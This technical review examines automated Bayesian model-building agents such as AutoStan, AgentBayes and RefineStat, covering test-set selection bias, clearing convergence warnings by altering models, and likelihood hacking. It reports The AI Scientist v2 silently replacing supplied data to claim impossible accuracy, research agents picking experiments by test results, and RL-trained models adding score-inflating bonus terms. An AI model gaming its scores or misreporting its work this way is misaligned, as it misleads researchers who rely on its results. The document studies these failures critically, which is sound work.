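| 5 | Tail weight of the Student-t fixed | 1.4020 | revert | no |
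| 6 | Different prior on the tail weight | 1.4015 | revert | no |
| 7 | Normal noise again | 1.4034 | revert | yes |

The final model scored 0.0025 better than the true process. No model can do that on average over unlimited new data, but the lead is too small to be clear evidence of overfitting to the test set. If the noise is normal, the log score of a single observation under the true process has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the average over 200 observations has a standard error of 0.05, which is 20 times the lead.

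Both scores come from the same test points, so much of this noise cancels, and it is fairer to compare the lead with the standard error of the difference between the scores. Each group's mean is estimated from 40 training observations, so the fitted model's estimate is off by about 0.16. The standard error of the difference in score between a fitted model and the true process is therefore roughly 0.16/√200, or 0.011. The lead is still less than a quarter of that.

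The starting model also beat the true process, by 0.0003, before the agent had selected anything. By the same approximation, a well-specified model should score about 0.012 worse than the true process, because it has to estimate the group means. The fitted means therefore happened to score about one standard error better than expected on this test set, and selection added only another 0.0022. Dürr says that the lead is not statistically meaningful and probably reflects mild overfitting to the test set. This overstates the role of overfitting, since most of the gap between the expected and observed scores was already there in round 0.

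The agent's decisions are more informative than its final score. It kept two features that the true process lacks: separate spreads and heavy-tailed noise. In round 7 it tried normal noise again to check that the heavy tails helped. Dürr describes this as a principled ablation, but the agent ran it on the same 200 test points that had favoured heavy tails in round 3, so a different result was very unlikely.

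Some of these differences may come from sampling noise rather than the test data. The change in round 1 rewrites the model without altering its posterior, so only sampling noise should change the score, which moved by 0.0001. In a smaller version of the dataset, with 40 test points, the same kind of change moved the score by 0.0015, two thirds of the agent's total gain on the larger version.

On a second dataset the agent went further from the true process. The data came from 15 groups, each following its own straight line, with 300 observations for training and 75 for testing. The table shows only the changes that the agent kept. Each gain in average log score is multiplied by 75 to give a total that can be compared with the threshold of 4.

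| Round | Change | NLPD | Gain in total log score | In the true process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One line for all groups | 1.8178 | | no |
| 1 | A separate line for each group | 1.3091 | 38.2 | yes |
| 2 | Correlated intercepts and slopes | 1.3073 | 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | Student-t noise | 1.3073 | 0.0 | no |
| 4 | Separate spread for each group | 1.3055 | 0.1 | no |
| 5 | A curve instead of a line | 1.2910 | 1.1 | no |
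| 7 | Curvature correlated with the rest | 1.2839 | 0.5 | no |
| 10 | A bend in each line at x = 0 | 1.2738 | 0.8 | no |

Round 1 found the main structure, and its gain of 38 was too large to be plausibly explained by noise. The six later changes gained 2.6 in total, less than the threshold for a single comparison. The bend at zero lowered the average by 0.010, but the average has a standard error of about 0.08. Dürr calls the bend a modelling artefact that improved the test score. After round 1 the agent made twelve edits and kept six, close to what the calculation above predicts for edits that make no difference. That agreement proves little, since some edits may have helped slightly and others clearly hurt. The final model scored 1.2738, still slightly worse than the true process at 1.2627.

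These observations come from a running system, but with only one run per dataset. The agent kept features that are not in the true process when the score improved by a trivial amount, but the runs don't show that this made its predictions on new data noticeably worse. A model with separate spreads and heavy tails includes the true model as a special case, so with enough data, fitting can nearly remove their effect.

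A stricter threshold could also reject correct changes. In the main case study, a regression with outliers and 200 test points, the agent reduced the NLPD from 2.16 to 1.23, compared with 1.14 for the true process. Most of the gain came from switching to a noise distribution that tolerates outliers. Later, the agent modelled the outliers as a separate component, fixing their spread at 10 to solve a convergence problem. Between these two changes, it had the model estimate the frequency of a wave in the data instead of assuming one, and the estimate was close to the true value of 1.2. That correct change improved the total log score by 0.2, about as much as the false changes above, so the score could not be used to distinguish them.

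### AgentBayes and the 730-point gain

Unlike AutoStan, *AgentBayes*, by Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, has no separate test set for scoring its models. It divides the work between two agents. One explores the data and the fitted models by running Python code, then writes a short report. The other turns the report into several Stan programs and fits them. After a set number of rounds, the system returns the program with the highest leave-one-out ELPD among those that fitted properly. The comparison with expert-written models uses the same ELPD.

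| Dataset | Observations | Expert | AgentBayes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Schools (test coaching) | 8 | −30.70 | −30.51 | +0.19 |
| Surgical (hospital mortality) | 12 | −40.29 | −38.49 | +1.80 |
| Dugongs | 27 | 22.52 | 24.90 | +2.38 |
| Peregrines | 40 | −142.19 | −148.23 | −6.04 |
| Radon | 12,573 | −17,020.07 | −16,285.98 | +734.09 |

Farhang and colleagues summarise this as matching or improving on the expert in four of five cases. For the three smallest datasets, "matching" is more accurate, because each gain is below 4, each dataset has well under 100 observations, and the comparison has no standard errors. Selection alone could produce these gains. If twenty candidates were exactly as good as the expert's model and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.3, the best would appear to lead by 2.4. In Vehtari's primate example, with 17 observations, the standard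 errors of such differences ranged from 0.6 to 2.5.

The peregrine result is easier to interpret because the builder lost. Selection favours the builder, whose best candidate is compared with a single fixed expert model, so selection cannot explain the loss. If anything, the true gap is wider than six points. Like the original BoxLM, Farhang and colleagues' version lost to the expert on this dataset, scoring −152.59.

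Selection cannot explain the radon gain either. Suppose the difference between the two models' log scores for a single house had a standard deviation of 1, which is high for two reasonable models. The total difference over 12,573 houses would have a standard error of 112, and picking the best of twenty equally good candidates would add about 210. The observed gain is more than three times that.

The case study identifies two causes, both faults in the benchmark's data. The column for the floor where each measurement was taken normally runs from 0 to 3, but about 2% of rows contain a 9, apparently a code for something else. The expert's model treats the column as a number, so it handles those measurements as if they were taken on the ninth floor. The exploring agent found the odd value, and the new model gives each code its own effect.

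The other fault concerns uranium, which the benchmark records by county. The agent found that 73 of 386 counties contained several uranium values, but it did not find the cause. Farhang and colleagues later found that the benchmark had merged counties in different states that have the same name, such as Franklin. The agent's model splits uranium into a part that varies between counties and a part that varies within them, and the two had opposite effects on radon.

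These discoveries explain less of the gain than the case study suggests. When Farhang and colleagues removed the exploring agent, the system found neither fault but still scored −16,571.64. That is 448 points better than the expert, so the system achieved about three fifths of the full gain without either repair.

A model can also be wrong even when its gain in score is real. The uranium fix works without anyone knowing the cause, which Farhang and colleagues count as a strength, but someone who knew the cause would separate the merged counties. The model still gives houses in different states the same county index, so any county effect it estimates for them is an average over unrelated places. The higher ELPD doesn't reveal this, because adjusting for bad data can raise the score just as a discovery about radon can.

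Farhang and colleagues say that leave-one-out ELPD needs no separate test set because it is already an out-of-sample measure. That is correct for a single model chosen in advance, but AgentBayes designs its models after examining every row, which raises the same problem as BoxLM's data-based priors. This hardly matters for the radon data, since two or three design decisions cannot adapt much to 12,573 rows, but it might matter for the eight schools data.

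### Choosing what to report

AutoStan and AgentBayes select by a fixed numerical rule. In broader research agents, a language model often judges which experiment is best after reading the plan, the code and all the results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether test-set results influence that judgement in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning projects and write papers about them.

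They invented a classification task that used sequences of coloured shapes following a hidden rule and could not have been in any training data. For each system, they took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, with a clear ranking that was the same on training, validation and test data. Then they made a second version of each set with the test results reversed, so that the experiment with the best validation result had the worst test result. A system that selects on validation data, as it should, would make the same choices in both versions. Each system chose 200 times per version.

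| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems followed the test results, and The AI Scientist v2 did so about half of the time even when everything else pointed to the worst candidate. Luo and colleagues tested the selection step that the systems use, but they constructed the conflict between validation and test results. In ordinary projects the two mostly agree, so the effect on reported accuracy would be smaller than these percentages suggest. A large gap between them might also make a careful human suspicious of the experiment, but the proper response would be to look for a fault, not to pick the candidate with the highest test result.

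A cruder way to get a good held-out score is to replace the data, as Luo and colleagues found in another test. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so no legitimate method could be expected to exceed 80% or 70% accuracy, respectively, on the test set. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with data it had generated, without looking at the test labels. Its finished papers did not always mention the replacement.

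Readers of such a paper are unlikely to notice selection. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to decide whether a project had reported only its most favourable results, using a balanced set of 200 examples. It was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than chance, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code. The assessment of AutoStan above was possible only because Dürr published the rejected versions along with the successful ones.

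### How much this matters in practice

Andrew Gelman considers selection a minor problem in good applied work. In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, he replies to Richard Artner, who had seen no research on how repeatedly replacing a model with a better one affects predictions on new data. Gelman writes that his own analyses would need "pretty minor" adjustments. He sees model building as part of a longer process that includes theory, new measurements and new experiments, and expects these to expose a model that fits only one dataset.

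Gelman agrees that bad analyses are different. His example is Daryl Bem's research on extrasensory perception, in which Bayesian methods would have left just as much room for picking striking results. But he would put all the comparisons into one hierarchical model instead of correcting such results afterwards. The model pulls the estimates towards zero and each other, so that no comparison stands out merely because somebody picked it. McLatchie and Vehtari suggest a similar approach to model selection, using a hierarchical model of the candidates' score differences, but leave it for future work.

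The AutoStan runs partly support Gelman. The gains that might be noise are much smaller than the gains that are certainly real (2.6 against 38 in the dataset with separate lines), so someone who only wants predictions could ignore the bias. The agent also behaved more like the careful analyst Gelman describes than like a random search, since its instructions forbid random changes and require a reason for each one it makes.

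But his argument relies on things an automated loop may not have. The clinic's builder cannot order new measurements, and no later experiment will test its model unless a person arranges one. Small gains also matter more to someone who reads the model as an explanation, because six tiny improvements that barely change the score can add five false statements about how the data arose.

Aki Vehtari raised this concern when Dürr presented AutoStan on the Stan forum. Vehtari was not surprised that it worked, because many worked examples of such models are public. He saw two problems with full automation: overfitting, and models that are harder to explain because nobody has thought about their components. He said both had been obvious in the Automatic Statistician years earlier. He would want to see the intermediate models' scores, give the agent more context, and specify some components for it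 to test. He thinks agents are useful for exploring models faster if people understand the output, because "they do make silly things, too". Dürr answered that held-out scores may limit overfitting somewhat, and that explainability is harder but people can at least read a Stan program.

Reading the program reveals its assumptions, but not how much evidence supports each one. AutoStan's only real dataset was a season of the Bundesliga, the German football league. The last change the agent kept gave every team its own home advantage. In Dürr's plot of the result, Dortmund benefits most from playing at home and Heidenheim not at all. The change improved the total log score over 99 test matches by 0.3. It may well be correct, but it can't be checked against the true process behind football results, which is unknown.

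## Clearing convergence warnings by changing the model

Most builders read the sampler's warnings as well as a prediction score. A builder can clear these warnings by editing the model, because a simpler posterior is easier to explore. Some edits make sampling easier without changing the model's assumptions. Others replace the model with a different one that is easier to fit.

### R-hat, effective sample size and the funnel

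The usual version of R-hat first cuts every chain in half, so that a chain which drifts over time disagrees with itself. Four chains of 1,000 draws become eight sequences of N = 500. If W is the average variance within a sequence and B is N times the variance of the sequence means, then

pooled variance = (N − 1)/N · W + B/N

R-hat is the square root of this pooled variance divided by W.

Suppose a posterior has two modes (peaks), one around 0 and one around 4, each with standard deviation 1. If two of four chains settle around 0 and the other two around 4, W is 1, the variance of the eight means is 4.6, and R-hat is 2.4. If all four chains settle around 0, R-hat is 1.0, and nothing in the output shows that the other mode exists.

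The effective sample size corrects the number of draws for the correlation between them:

effective sample size = number of draws / (1 + 2 · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …))

Here ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If it starts at 0.9 and falls by 10% with each step, 4,000 draws are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing separate effective sample sizes for the bulk and the tails of the distribution, since a sampler can explore the bulk well and the tails badly. Their formula also accounts for disagreement between chains, so chains stuck in different modes give an effective sample size close to the number of modes.

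The standard example of a difficult posterior is the eight schools dataset, which records how much a coaching programme raised test scores at each school. The first school's estimate is 28 points with a standard error of 15. The usual model treats the true effects θⱼ as draws from a shared distribution:

θⱼ ~ normal(μ, τ)

yⱼ ~ normal(θⱼ, σⱼ)

The spread τ is unknown. If it is 10, the true effects can differ by many points, but if it is 0.1, all eight must lie within a few tenths of μ. The posterior of any θⱼ, plotted against the logarithm of τ, looks like a funnel that is wide at large τ and narrow at small τ.

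When Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the path it simulates becomes unstable if its steps are longer than 2s. Steps that suit the mouth are therefore far too long for the neck. The software reports a divergence when the path's total energy, which should stay constant, changes by more than a set amount. In *Sampling the Funnel*, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) suggest plotting the divergences against τ, where they tend to gather at low values. They also warn that a chain that never enters the neck can look well mixed.

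Vehtari and colleagues fitted this model with cautious settings meant to reduce divergences, but still got many. The 4,000 draws of τ had an effective sample size of 67 in the bulk and 82 in the tails. One chain never reached the smallest values of τ, and another spent too long stuck there. Such a run gives biased estimates. The region it explores badly is not negligible, since direct calculation under flat priors on μ and τ shows that about a fifth of the posterior lies below τ = 2.

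### Four ways to stop the warnings

The builder can rewrite the same model in coordinates that are easier to sample, tighten a prior, fix a parameter or drop the hierarchy. All four changes remove the funnel, but they lead to different conclusions about the schools. The figures below come from calculations on the eight schools data, not from a builder's run. Priors are flat except where a revision changes them, and ± marks one posterior standard deviation.

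| Revision | Effect at the first school | Probability that τ is below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact answer) | 11 ± 8 | 0.20 |
| Same model, easier coordinates | 11 ± 8 | 0.20 |
| Tight prior, τ ~ normal(5, 1) | 10 ± 6 | 0.002 |
| τ fixed at 10 | 14 ± 9 | 0 |
| No hierarchy, one effect for all schools | 8 ± 4 | 1 |
| No hierarchy, unrelated effects | 28 ± 15 | not defined |

In the easier coordinates, called non-centred, the program samples a standardised effect zⱼ ~ normal(0, 1) and computes θⱼ = μ + τ · zⱼ. This gives θⱼ the same distribution as before, so every conclusion stays the same apart from simulation noise. The sampler now works with zⱼ, whose scale hardly depends on τ here because the data are weak. When Vehtari and colleagues ran this version with the same settings, it produced no divergences, and every R-hat and effective sample size met their thresholds.

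Non-centring doesn't work for every dataset. In *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013), Michael Betancourt and Mark Girolami varied the noise in a simulated hierarchical dataset and found that the non-centred version was the most efficient when the data were noisy. With precise data, the likelihood makes zⱼ and τ dependent on each other, and the funnel returns in the new coordinates. If some groups have a lot of data and others have little, there may be no single version that suits them all. A builder that has tried both versions without success has more reason to change the model's assumptions.

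Tightening the prior removes the neck by making it improbable. The tight prior in the table practically rules out the possibility that the schools hardly differ, but the data alone do not rule it out. This prior would be legitimate if earlier coaching studies had found spreads of about 5 points, and Gelman and colleagues list adding prior information among the remedies for computational trouble. If the only reason for the prior is that it stopped the warnings, the available evidence does not justify the narrower interval.

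Fixing τ at 10 goes further, because no amount of data can then change it. This value is close to the standard deviation of the eight observed effects (10.4), so it is a natural choice for a builder that inspects the data. But that spread includes measurement error, and treating all of it as real differences between schools raises the first school's estimate from 11 to 14.

Removing the hierarchy changes the conclusions most. The uncertainty about the first school is half what it should be if all schools share one effect, and nearly twice what it should be if their effects are unrelated. With unrelated effects, the estimate for that school also returns to its raw value of 28.

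The cross-validation score would not reveal this damage. The model with one common effect has an exact leave-one-out ELPD of −30.56, slightly better than the −30.70 reported for the expert's hierarchical program. With only eight observations, this difference is not meaningful, but a builder that selects for no warnings and the highest ELPD would delete the hierarchy.

### New seeds, and modes that every chain misses

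A builder can also clear a warning just by rerunning the sampler with a new random seed. Suppose a second mode holds a fifth of the posterior, and each chain has a one in ten chance of reaching it from a random starting point. With four chains, all of them miss it in 66% of runs, and R-hat shows no problem. If the builder reruns after every warning, up to three runs in total, it gets a clean result 96% of the time. Almost every clean result omits a fifth of the posterior, because the builder discards the runs that found both modes. These figures are calculated, not observed, but the problem applies to any loop that retries the fit and keeps the last result.

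Choosing the starting points can do similar harm. Vehtari and colleagues stress that R-hat works best when the chains start far apart. A common PyMC error occurs when the model cannot be evaluated at its starting point, and the easiest fix is to supply a point where it can. If all the chains start at that same point, they are more likely to agree even when they haven't converged.

Better versions of R-hat still detect only differences between chains, so they cannot reveal a region that no chain visited. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compute R-hat separately at different quantiles, which reveals some failures that other versions miss. They still call convergence diagnosis "an essentially unsolved problem".

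Diagnostics also have a theoretical limit. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) considers a diagnostic that is given the complete rule by which a chain moves, its starting point, and a correct upper bound on its convergence time. The diagnostic only has to distinguish chains that are close to their target at time t from chains that are still far from it at a later time. The paper proves that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in a class called SZK, which computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. Checking convergence from every starting point is coNP-hard, which is stronger evidence that no efficient method exists.

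These theorems cover all possible diagnostics, but they concern the worst case. They do not imply that R-hat often fails on ordinary regressions, and most chains people run in practice are probably much easier to judge. Under the usual assumptions, the theorems do rule out a fast check that no unconverged chain could pass.

### AutoStan's outlier scale

In AutoStan's main case study, a regression with outliers, the agent set a parameter to a fixed value. Dürr had shifted about 6% of the 500 training points up or down by 10 to 15 units. The agent modelled the data as a mixture of two normal distributions around the same curve, one with ordinary noise that varied with the predictor x and the other with a constant outlier scale.

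| Round | Outlier scale | NLPD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | estimated | 1.2635 | keep |
| 9 | fixed at 10 | 1.2325 | keep |
| 10 | estimated, with a new prior | 1.3529 (R-hat 1.52) | revert |
| 11 | fixed at 10, more flexible ordinary noise | 1.2256 | keep |

Dürr attributes the R-hat of 1.52 to label switching: if the program doesn't specify which component is the wide one, the two can take different roles in different chains. Dürr treats the two assignments as equivalent, but if they were, swapping them would not change the predictions, and the score in round 10 became much worse. The components are not interchangeable, because only one has a spread that depends on x. A chain that swapped them would have to treat the ordinary noise as constant, which is wrong for these data. The high R-hat probably reflected a second, worse explanation of the data.

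The agent chose 10 after inspecting the training data, which was a reasonable guess. The best single value for shifts between 10 and 15 is about 12.6, and thirty outliers would determine it to within about 1.6. Fixing the scale removed that uncertainty from the model. The improvement in score probably came from preventing the swap. It is not evidence that 10 is right, because the test set contains no outliers and almost any large value would have scored about the same.

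Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the model is for. Dürr acknowledges that setting priors from the data mixes up prior and likelihood, but finds it acceptable for prediction because the test set still measures performance fairly. That seems right for predicting ordinary observations. But it matters a good deal to someone studying the outliers themselves, such as an engineer with a faulty sensor. An outlier of more than 30 units is about six times as likely with a scale of 12.6 as with a scale of 10, and the fitted model doesn't show that the scale is uncertain.

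Dürr suggests that users who want inference replace such choices with their own prior beliefs before a final run. That wouldn't be simple here, because round 10 put a prior on the scale and the chains failed to agree. A better repair would be to constrain the outlier scale to be larger than the ordinary noise, which prevents the swap and still lets the data determine the value.

In a less noticeable case, the agent added a false bend at x = 0 to each group's straight line. When it later let the data determine the bend's position, sampling produced 282 divergences and an R-hat of 1.63, and the agent went back to the fixed position. A bend that doesn't exist has no position to estimate, so the warnings may have been a clue that the bend was false. Dürr counts the return to the fixed position as one sign that the agent recognises needless complexity, but the agent kept the false bend, which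 samples without trouble when its position is fixed.

### RefineStat's acceptance rule

In AutoStan, the agent decides how much weight to give a warning. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) instead turns the warnings into a formal acceptance rule. A small language model with at most eight billion parameters writes a PyMC program under constraints that block invalid code. The system fits the program and computes seven pass-or-fail indicators.

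| Indicator | Passes if | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat | at most 1.05 for every parameter | agreement between chains |
| Bulk effective sample size | at least 400 | precision in the centre |
| Tail effective sample size | at least 100 | precision in the tails |
| Divergences | none | accuracy of the simulated paths |
| Energy diagnostic (BFMI) | above a threshold | movement between energy levels |
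| Pareto k | at most 0.7 for 80% of observations | reliability of the cross-validation shortcut |
| ELPD | a finite number | whether a score exists |

A program that passes five of the seven is acceptable. Otherwise the system rewrites the likelihood, and after two such attempts it rewrites the priors. It stops when it has four acceptable programs or has made a hundred attempts, and returns the acceptable program with the highest ELPD.

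The first five indicators depend only on the sampler's output, so the data affect them only through the shape of the posterior. Pareto k is closer to a check of the model, since it becomes large when single observations strongly influence the fit, which can be a sign of misspecification. But the indicator allows a fifth of the observations to exceed the limit, and a program can fail it completely and still pass overall. The ELPD indicator requires only that the score is finite.

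A badly wrong model can pass all seven indicators. The dugong dataset contains 27 animals between 1.8 and 2.7 metres long. Suppose a program ignores age and treats each length as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1,000 metres. Its posterior is a simple bell curve that any sampler explores easily, no animal has much influence, and the ELPD is finite, at about −211. Only the final ranking by ELPD would count against the program, and only if the four programs included a better one.

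The published results show the same gap between reliable sampling and good fit. This selection includes programs written by three of the language models. DQ-7B is a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1.

| Dataset | Language model | Indicators passed | ELPD | Expert's ELPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dugongs | DQ-7B | 7 | 8.35 | 22.43 |
| Surgical | DQ-7B | 7 | −46.51 | −39.73 |
| Peregrines | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | −172.98 | −112.60 |
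| Peregrines | DQ-7B | 6.5 | −114.29 | −112.60 |
| Eight schools | DQ-7B | 5 | −30.68 | −30.70 |
| Simulated counts | CodeGemma | 7 | −22.76 | −26.53 |

On the peregrine data, the program with the perfect reliability score predicted far worse than the one that sometimes failed an indicator. The last row shows that a program can have both a perfect score and a high ELPD.

The eight schools row is the most relevant to the funnel. DQ-7B's programs had 102 divergences and an effective sample size of 219, so they failed two indicators, the most the rule allows. (The paper calls these figures means, but they may be medians, because some of its entries pair a mean of zero divergences with a positive standard deviation, which is impossible for a count.) CodeGemma's programs for the same data typically passed all seven indicators and scored −31.46. If one run had produced both kinds of program, the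 rule would have returned the one with divergences because its score was higher by a negligible 0.8.

The rule does reject the worst programs. When chains disagree badly, a program usually fails three indicators, R-hat and both effective sample sizes. On the simulated counts, one program written without RefineStat had an R-hat of 4.13 and 1,634 divergences, yet its ELPD of −21.61 looked better than the expert's. It passed only three indicators, so the rule would have rejected it. RefineStat also raised the share of programs that ran at all from about 10% to between 45% and 50%, which is useful progress for such small models. With one exception, its reliability scores matched or exceeded those of unconstrained generation. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no prior or posterior predictive checks, so its reliability score covers only part of the recommended workflow.

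Rewriting the likelihood to fix sampling can also change the modeling problem. Kanda and colleagues show three programs for the peregrine data as examples of structural exploration. The first predicts the count C from the year. The second predicts C from a formula containing C itself. The third predicts a different variable, N, and uses C as a predictor, so its ELPD is not comparable with the first program's. Kanda and colleagues give no scores for the three programs and don't say whether the rule accepted any of them. But none of the indicators checks which variable the program predicts or whether that variable is also a predictor.

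### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, which tests a program on simulated data with known parameter values, can reveal that a sampler keeps missing a funnel's neck even when R-hat looks fine. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) draw parameter values θ* from the prior, use them to simulate a dataset y*, and fit the program to y*. They keep M posterior draws and count how many give a chosen test quantity, such as one of the parameters, a lower value than θ* does.

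If the program and the sampler are correct, θ* and the posterior draws have the same distribution given y*, so the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to M. Its histogram over many repetitions should therefore be flat.

A program that returns draws from the prior also gives a flat histogram, because θ* and the M draws are independent draws from the same distribution. Modrák and colleagues prove that this program passes for every test quantity that does not depend on the data. The check can also miss programs that use only part of the data, for instance because an indexing error drops one observation.

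Modrák and colleagues recommend test quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood of the whole simulated dataset. Since θ* generated y*, it usually gives y* a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does, so if a program returns the prior, the counts pile up at the high end. In their tests on a simple normal model, it took a handful of simulated datasets to expose a program that returned the prior, and about twenty to expose one that ignored one of three observations. When a program ignored one of twenty observations, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although the likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed it fairly quickly. They also prove that for any incorrect posterior, some data-dependent quantity exposes it, but the one they construct requires knowing the correct posterior, so it has no practical use.

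Even with these quantities, the method only tests whether the program correctly fits the simulator's model. A builder that fixes τ at 10 or deletes the hierarchy will pass if it makes the same change in both the simulator and the program.

The result changes if the builder cannot edit the simulator. With data simulated from the original hierarchical model, the non-centred program would still pass. Programs with a fixed τ, a tighter prior or no hierarchy would generally fail, because their posteriors are wrong for those data. This follows from the definition of the test, which neither AutoStan nor RefineStat runs. The test would distinguish a change of coordinates from a change of assumptions, but it would also flag correct changes of assumption, so someone would still have to judge the flagged changes on other evidence.

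## Programs that inflate their own likelihood score

A log score compares models fairly only if every model has the same total probability to distribute. A proper model has a total of 1, so it can make some datasets more probable only by making others less probable. Most probabilistic programming languages don't enforce this limit. A program can therefore report a high likelihood for every possible dataset, and a builder that ranks programs by score will rank it above a proper one.

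In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) call it likelihood hacking when a program inflates its own likelihood score. They observed it in language models trained by reinforcement learning to write high-scoring programs, and they designed a restricted programming language that rules it out.

### Total mass

Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes. A standard model gives the coin an unknown probability of heads and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Averaged over that prior, the probability is 1/4 for three heads, 1/4 for three tails, and 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences. The eight probabilities add up to 1.

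In general, let Z(y) be the likelihood that a program reports for dataset y after averaging over its unknowns. The program's total mass is

M = sum of Z(y) over all possible datasets y

with an integral instead of a sum for continuous data. By Karwowski and colleagues' definition, a program hacks the likelihood if M differs from 1 for any setting of its fixed inputs, such as the predictors in a regression.

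The definition of "hacking" depends only on the program, not on intent. It covers programs that understate the likelihood as well as those that inflate it, including many written with no intent to deceive. If a Stan program specifies no prior for a parameter, Stan uses a flat prior with density 1 everywhere. When that parameter is the mean of a single normal observation, the program reports a likelihood of 1 for every possible value of the observation, so M is infinite. Analysts often use flat priors without harm, because multiplying the likelihood by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. Flat priors cause a problem when someone uses the reported likelihood to compare programs.

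A sampler needs only the relative probabilities of parameter values, so Stan, PyMC, Pyro and several other probabilistic programming languages let users add any term to the log density. Statisticians use this to write priors and mixtures that the language doesn't provide.

### Three ways to change the total mass

Karwowski and colleagues show the main mechanisms by making small changes to a regression in which y is normally distributed with mean β · x and standard deviation 1.

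One program scores y against the sum of two identical normal densities. This doubles the likelihood of every possible y, so M is 2 and the score rises by log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), per observation. Summing a thousand copies would raise it by 6.9 nats per observation. A proper mixture would give each of the two copies a weight of one half, leaving the likelihood unchanged.

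Another program scores the same observation twice, which squares its density. This doesn't always raise the score. The squared density of a normal distribution with standard deviation s has a total mass of 0.28/s. At s = 1 the mass is below 1 and the score falls. At s = 0.1 the density near the centre is about 4, so counting an observation there twice raises the score by 1.4 nats. The effect therefore depends on the units. Double counting can raise the score for lengths with a spread of 0.1 metres but lowers it for the same lengths in centimetres. It can never raise the score for binary data or counts, because their probabilities cannot exceed 1. Double counting also damages the fit by making the posterior as narrow as if there were twice as much data.

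The last program adds a free bonus to the log score:

log(1 + exp(−10 · (|β| − 5)))

The bonus is about 50 when β is near zero and falls by 10 for each unit β moves away from it. With a standard normal prior on β, log M is about 47. The bonus also pulls the estimated slope towards zero, so it distorts the model as well as the score. A constant bonus would be harder to notice because it does not change the posterior, so R-hat, divergences and posterior predictive checks would give the same results with or without it.

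### Why held-out data do not help

Testing on held-out data detects a model that has memorised its training data, but it will miss an inflated mass if the untrusted program also computes the held-out score.

Suppose M is finite, and let q be the proper distribution obtained by dividing the reported likelihood by M. Averaged over unlimited new data, the score is

average score = log M − H − KL(truth ‖ q)

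Here H is the entropy of the true process, which no model can change, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the builder is supposed to reduce. With more test data, we can estimate the average more precisely, but we still cannot tell how much of it comes from log M.

In the coin example, if the probability of heads is itself drawn uniformly, the true process scores −1.94 nats on average over three flips, while a program that always assumes a fair coin scores −2.08. Modelling the coin perfectly would therefore raise the fair-coin program's score by 0.14 nats, whereas adding a single line can raise it by 10.

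Karwowski and colleagues observed inflated held-out scores in a second experiment, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote Stan programs for a one-dimensional regression. Each program received eight training points and eight test points. Its reward was the average increase in the log of Z when the evaluator added one test point to the training data. Taking a difference cancels a constant bonus, but not one that depends on the observations. One program's model only added the squared distance between each observation and the regression line to the score, so worse predictions scored higher. It scored 1,841.57, while the average reward was −2.86. The true process would have scored about −2.25, as calculated from the noise level.

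Training did not lead the language model to adopt this exploit. The model's output narrowed until only about 5% of its programs were distinct, and most of those were ordinary regressions. The share of program groups containing an exploit rose somewhat, but the 95% interval for the trend included zero. One of the system prompts also gave the model some help in finding exploits. It showed a program that scored the data twice and described it as a "compact high-score pattern", although Karwowski and colleagues had checked that none of their examples scored unusually well.

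### The coin-flip experiment

The main experiment used PyMC and Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. At each training step, the researchers drew three new coin flips for each of five prompts and requested 160 programs per prompt. The reward was the log of Z for those flips, which were the training data. They estimated it with sequential Monte Carlo, which moved a population of 500 parameter values from the prior to the posterior. The training algorithm compared each program's reward with the average for its prompt.

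Each dataset consisted of three binary observations, so a program that does not inflate its score cannot give a dataset a probability above 1, and its reward cannot exceed 0. The researchers could also test a program exactly by running it on all eight possible datasets and adding up the probabilities. They flagged the program if the logarithm of the total was more than 0.05 away from zero, a margin meant to absorb numerical error.

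The researchers did two runs, of 29 and 28 steps, and applied the mass test to five to ten programs every five steps. By step 5, each run had produced a flagged program. The most extreme rewards were between +7 and +20, a ceiling they had set to keep training stable. Every program with a reward above +3 contained a free bonus term. The table shows some of these terms, in which p is the coin's probability of heads.

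| Bonus added to the log score | Training step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of 9.21 | 2 | +8.39 |
| +10 if p is near one half, −1,000 otherwise | 1 | +5.36 |
| About −10 · log p | 2 | +20 (ceiling) |
| About −log p − log(1 − p) | 6 | +11.08 |
| Log of the number of flips plus one (1.39) | 6 | −0.51 |

Looking for impossible rewards would miss the last program, whose reward is below zero and looks normal even though its mass is four times too large. Another program computed p from the observed flips. If it runs as written, p equals the observation, every dataset gets probability 1, and the total mass is 8. Its reward would be exactly 0, which is suspiciously good but not impossible. One of RefineStat's peregrine programs had a similar fault, predicting a count from a formula that contained the count.

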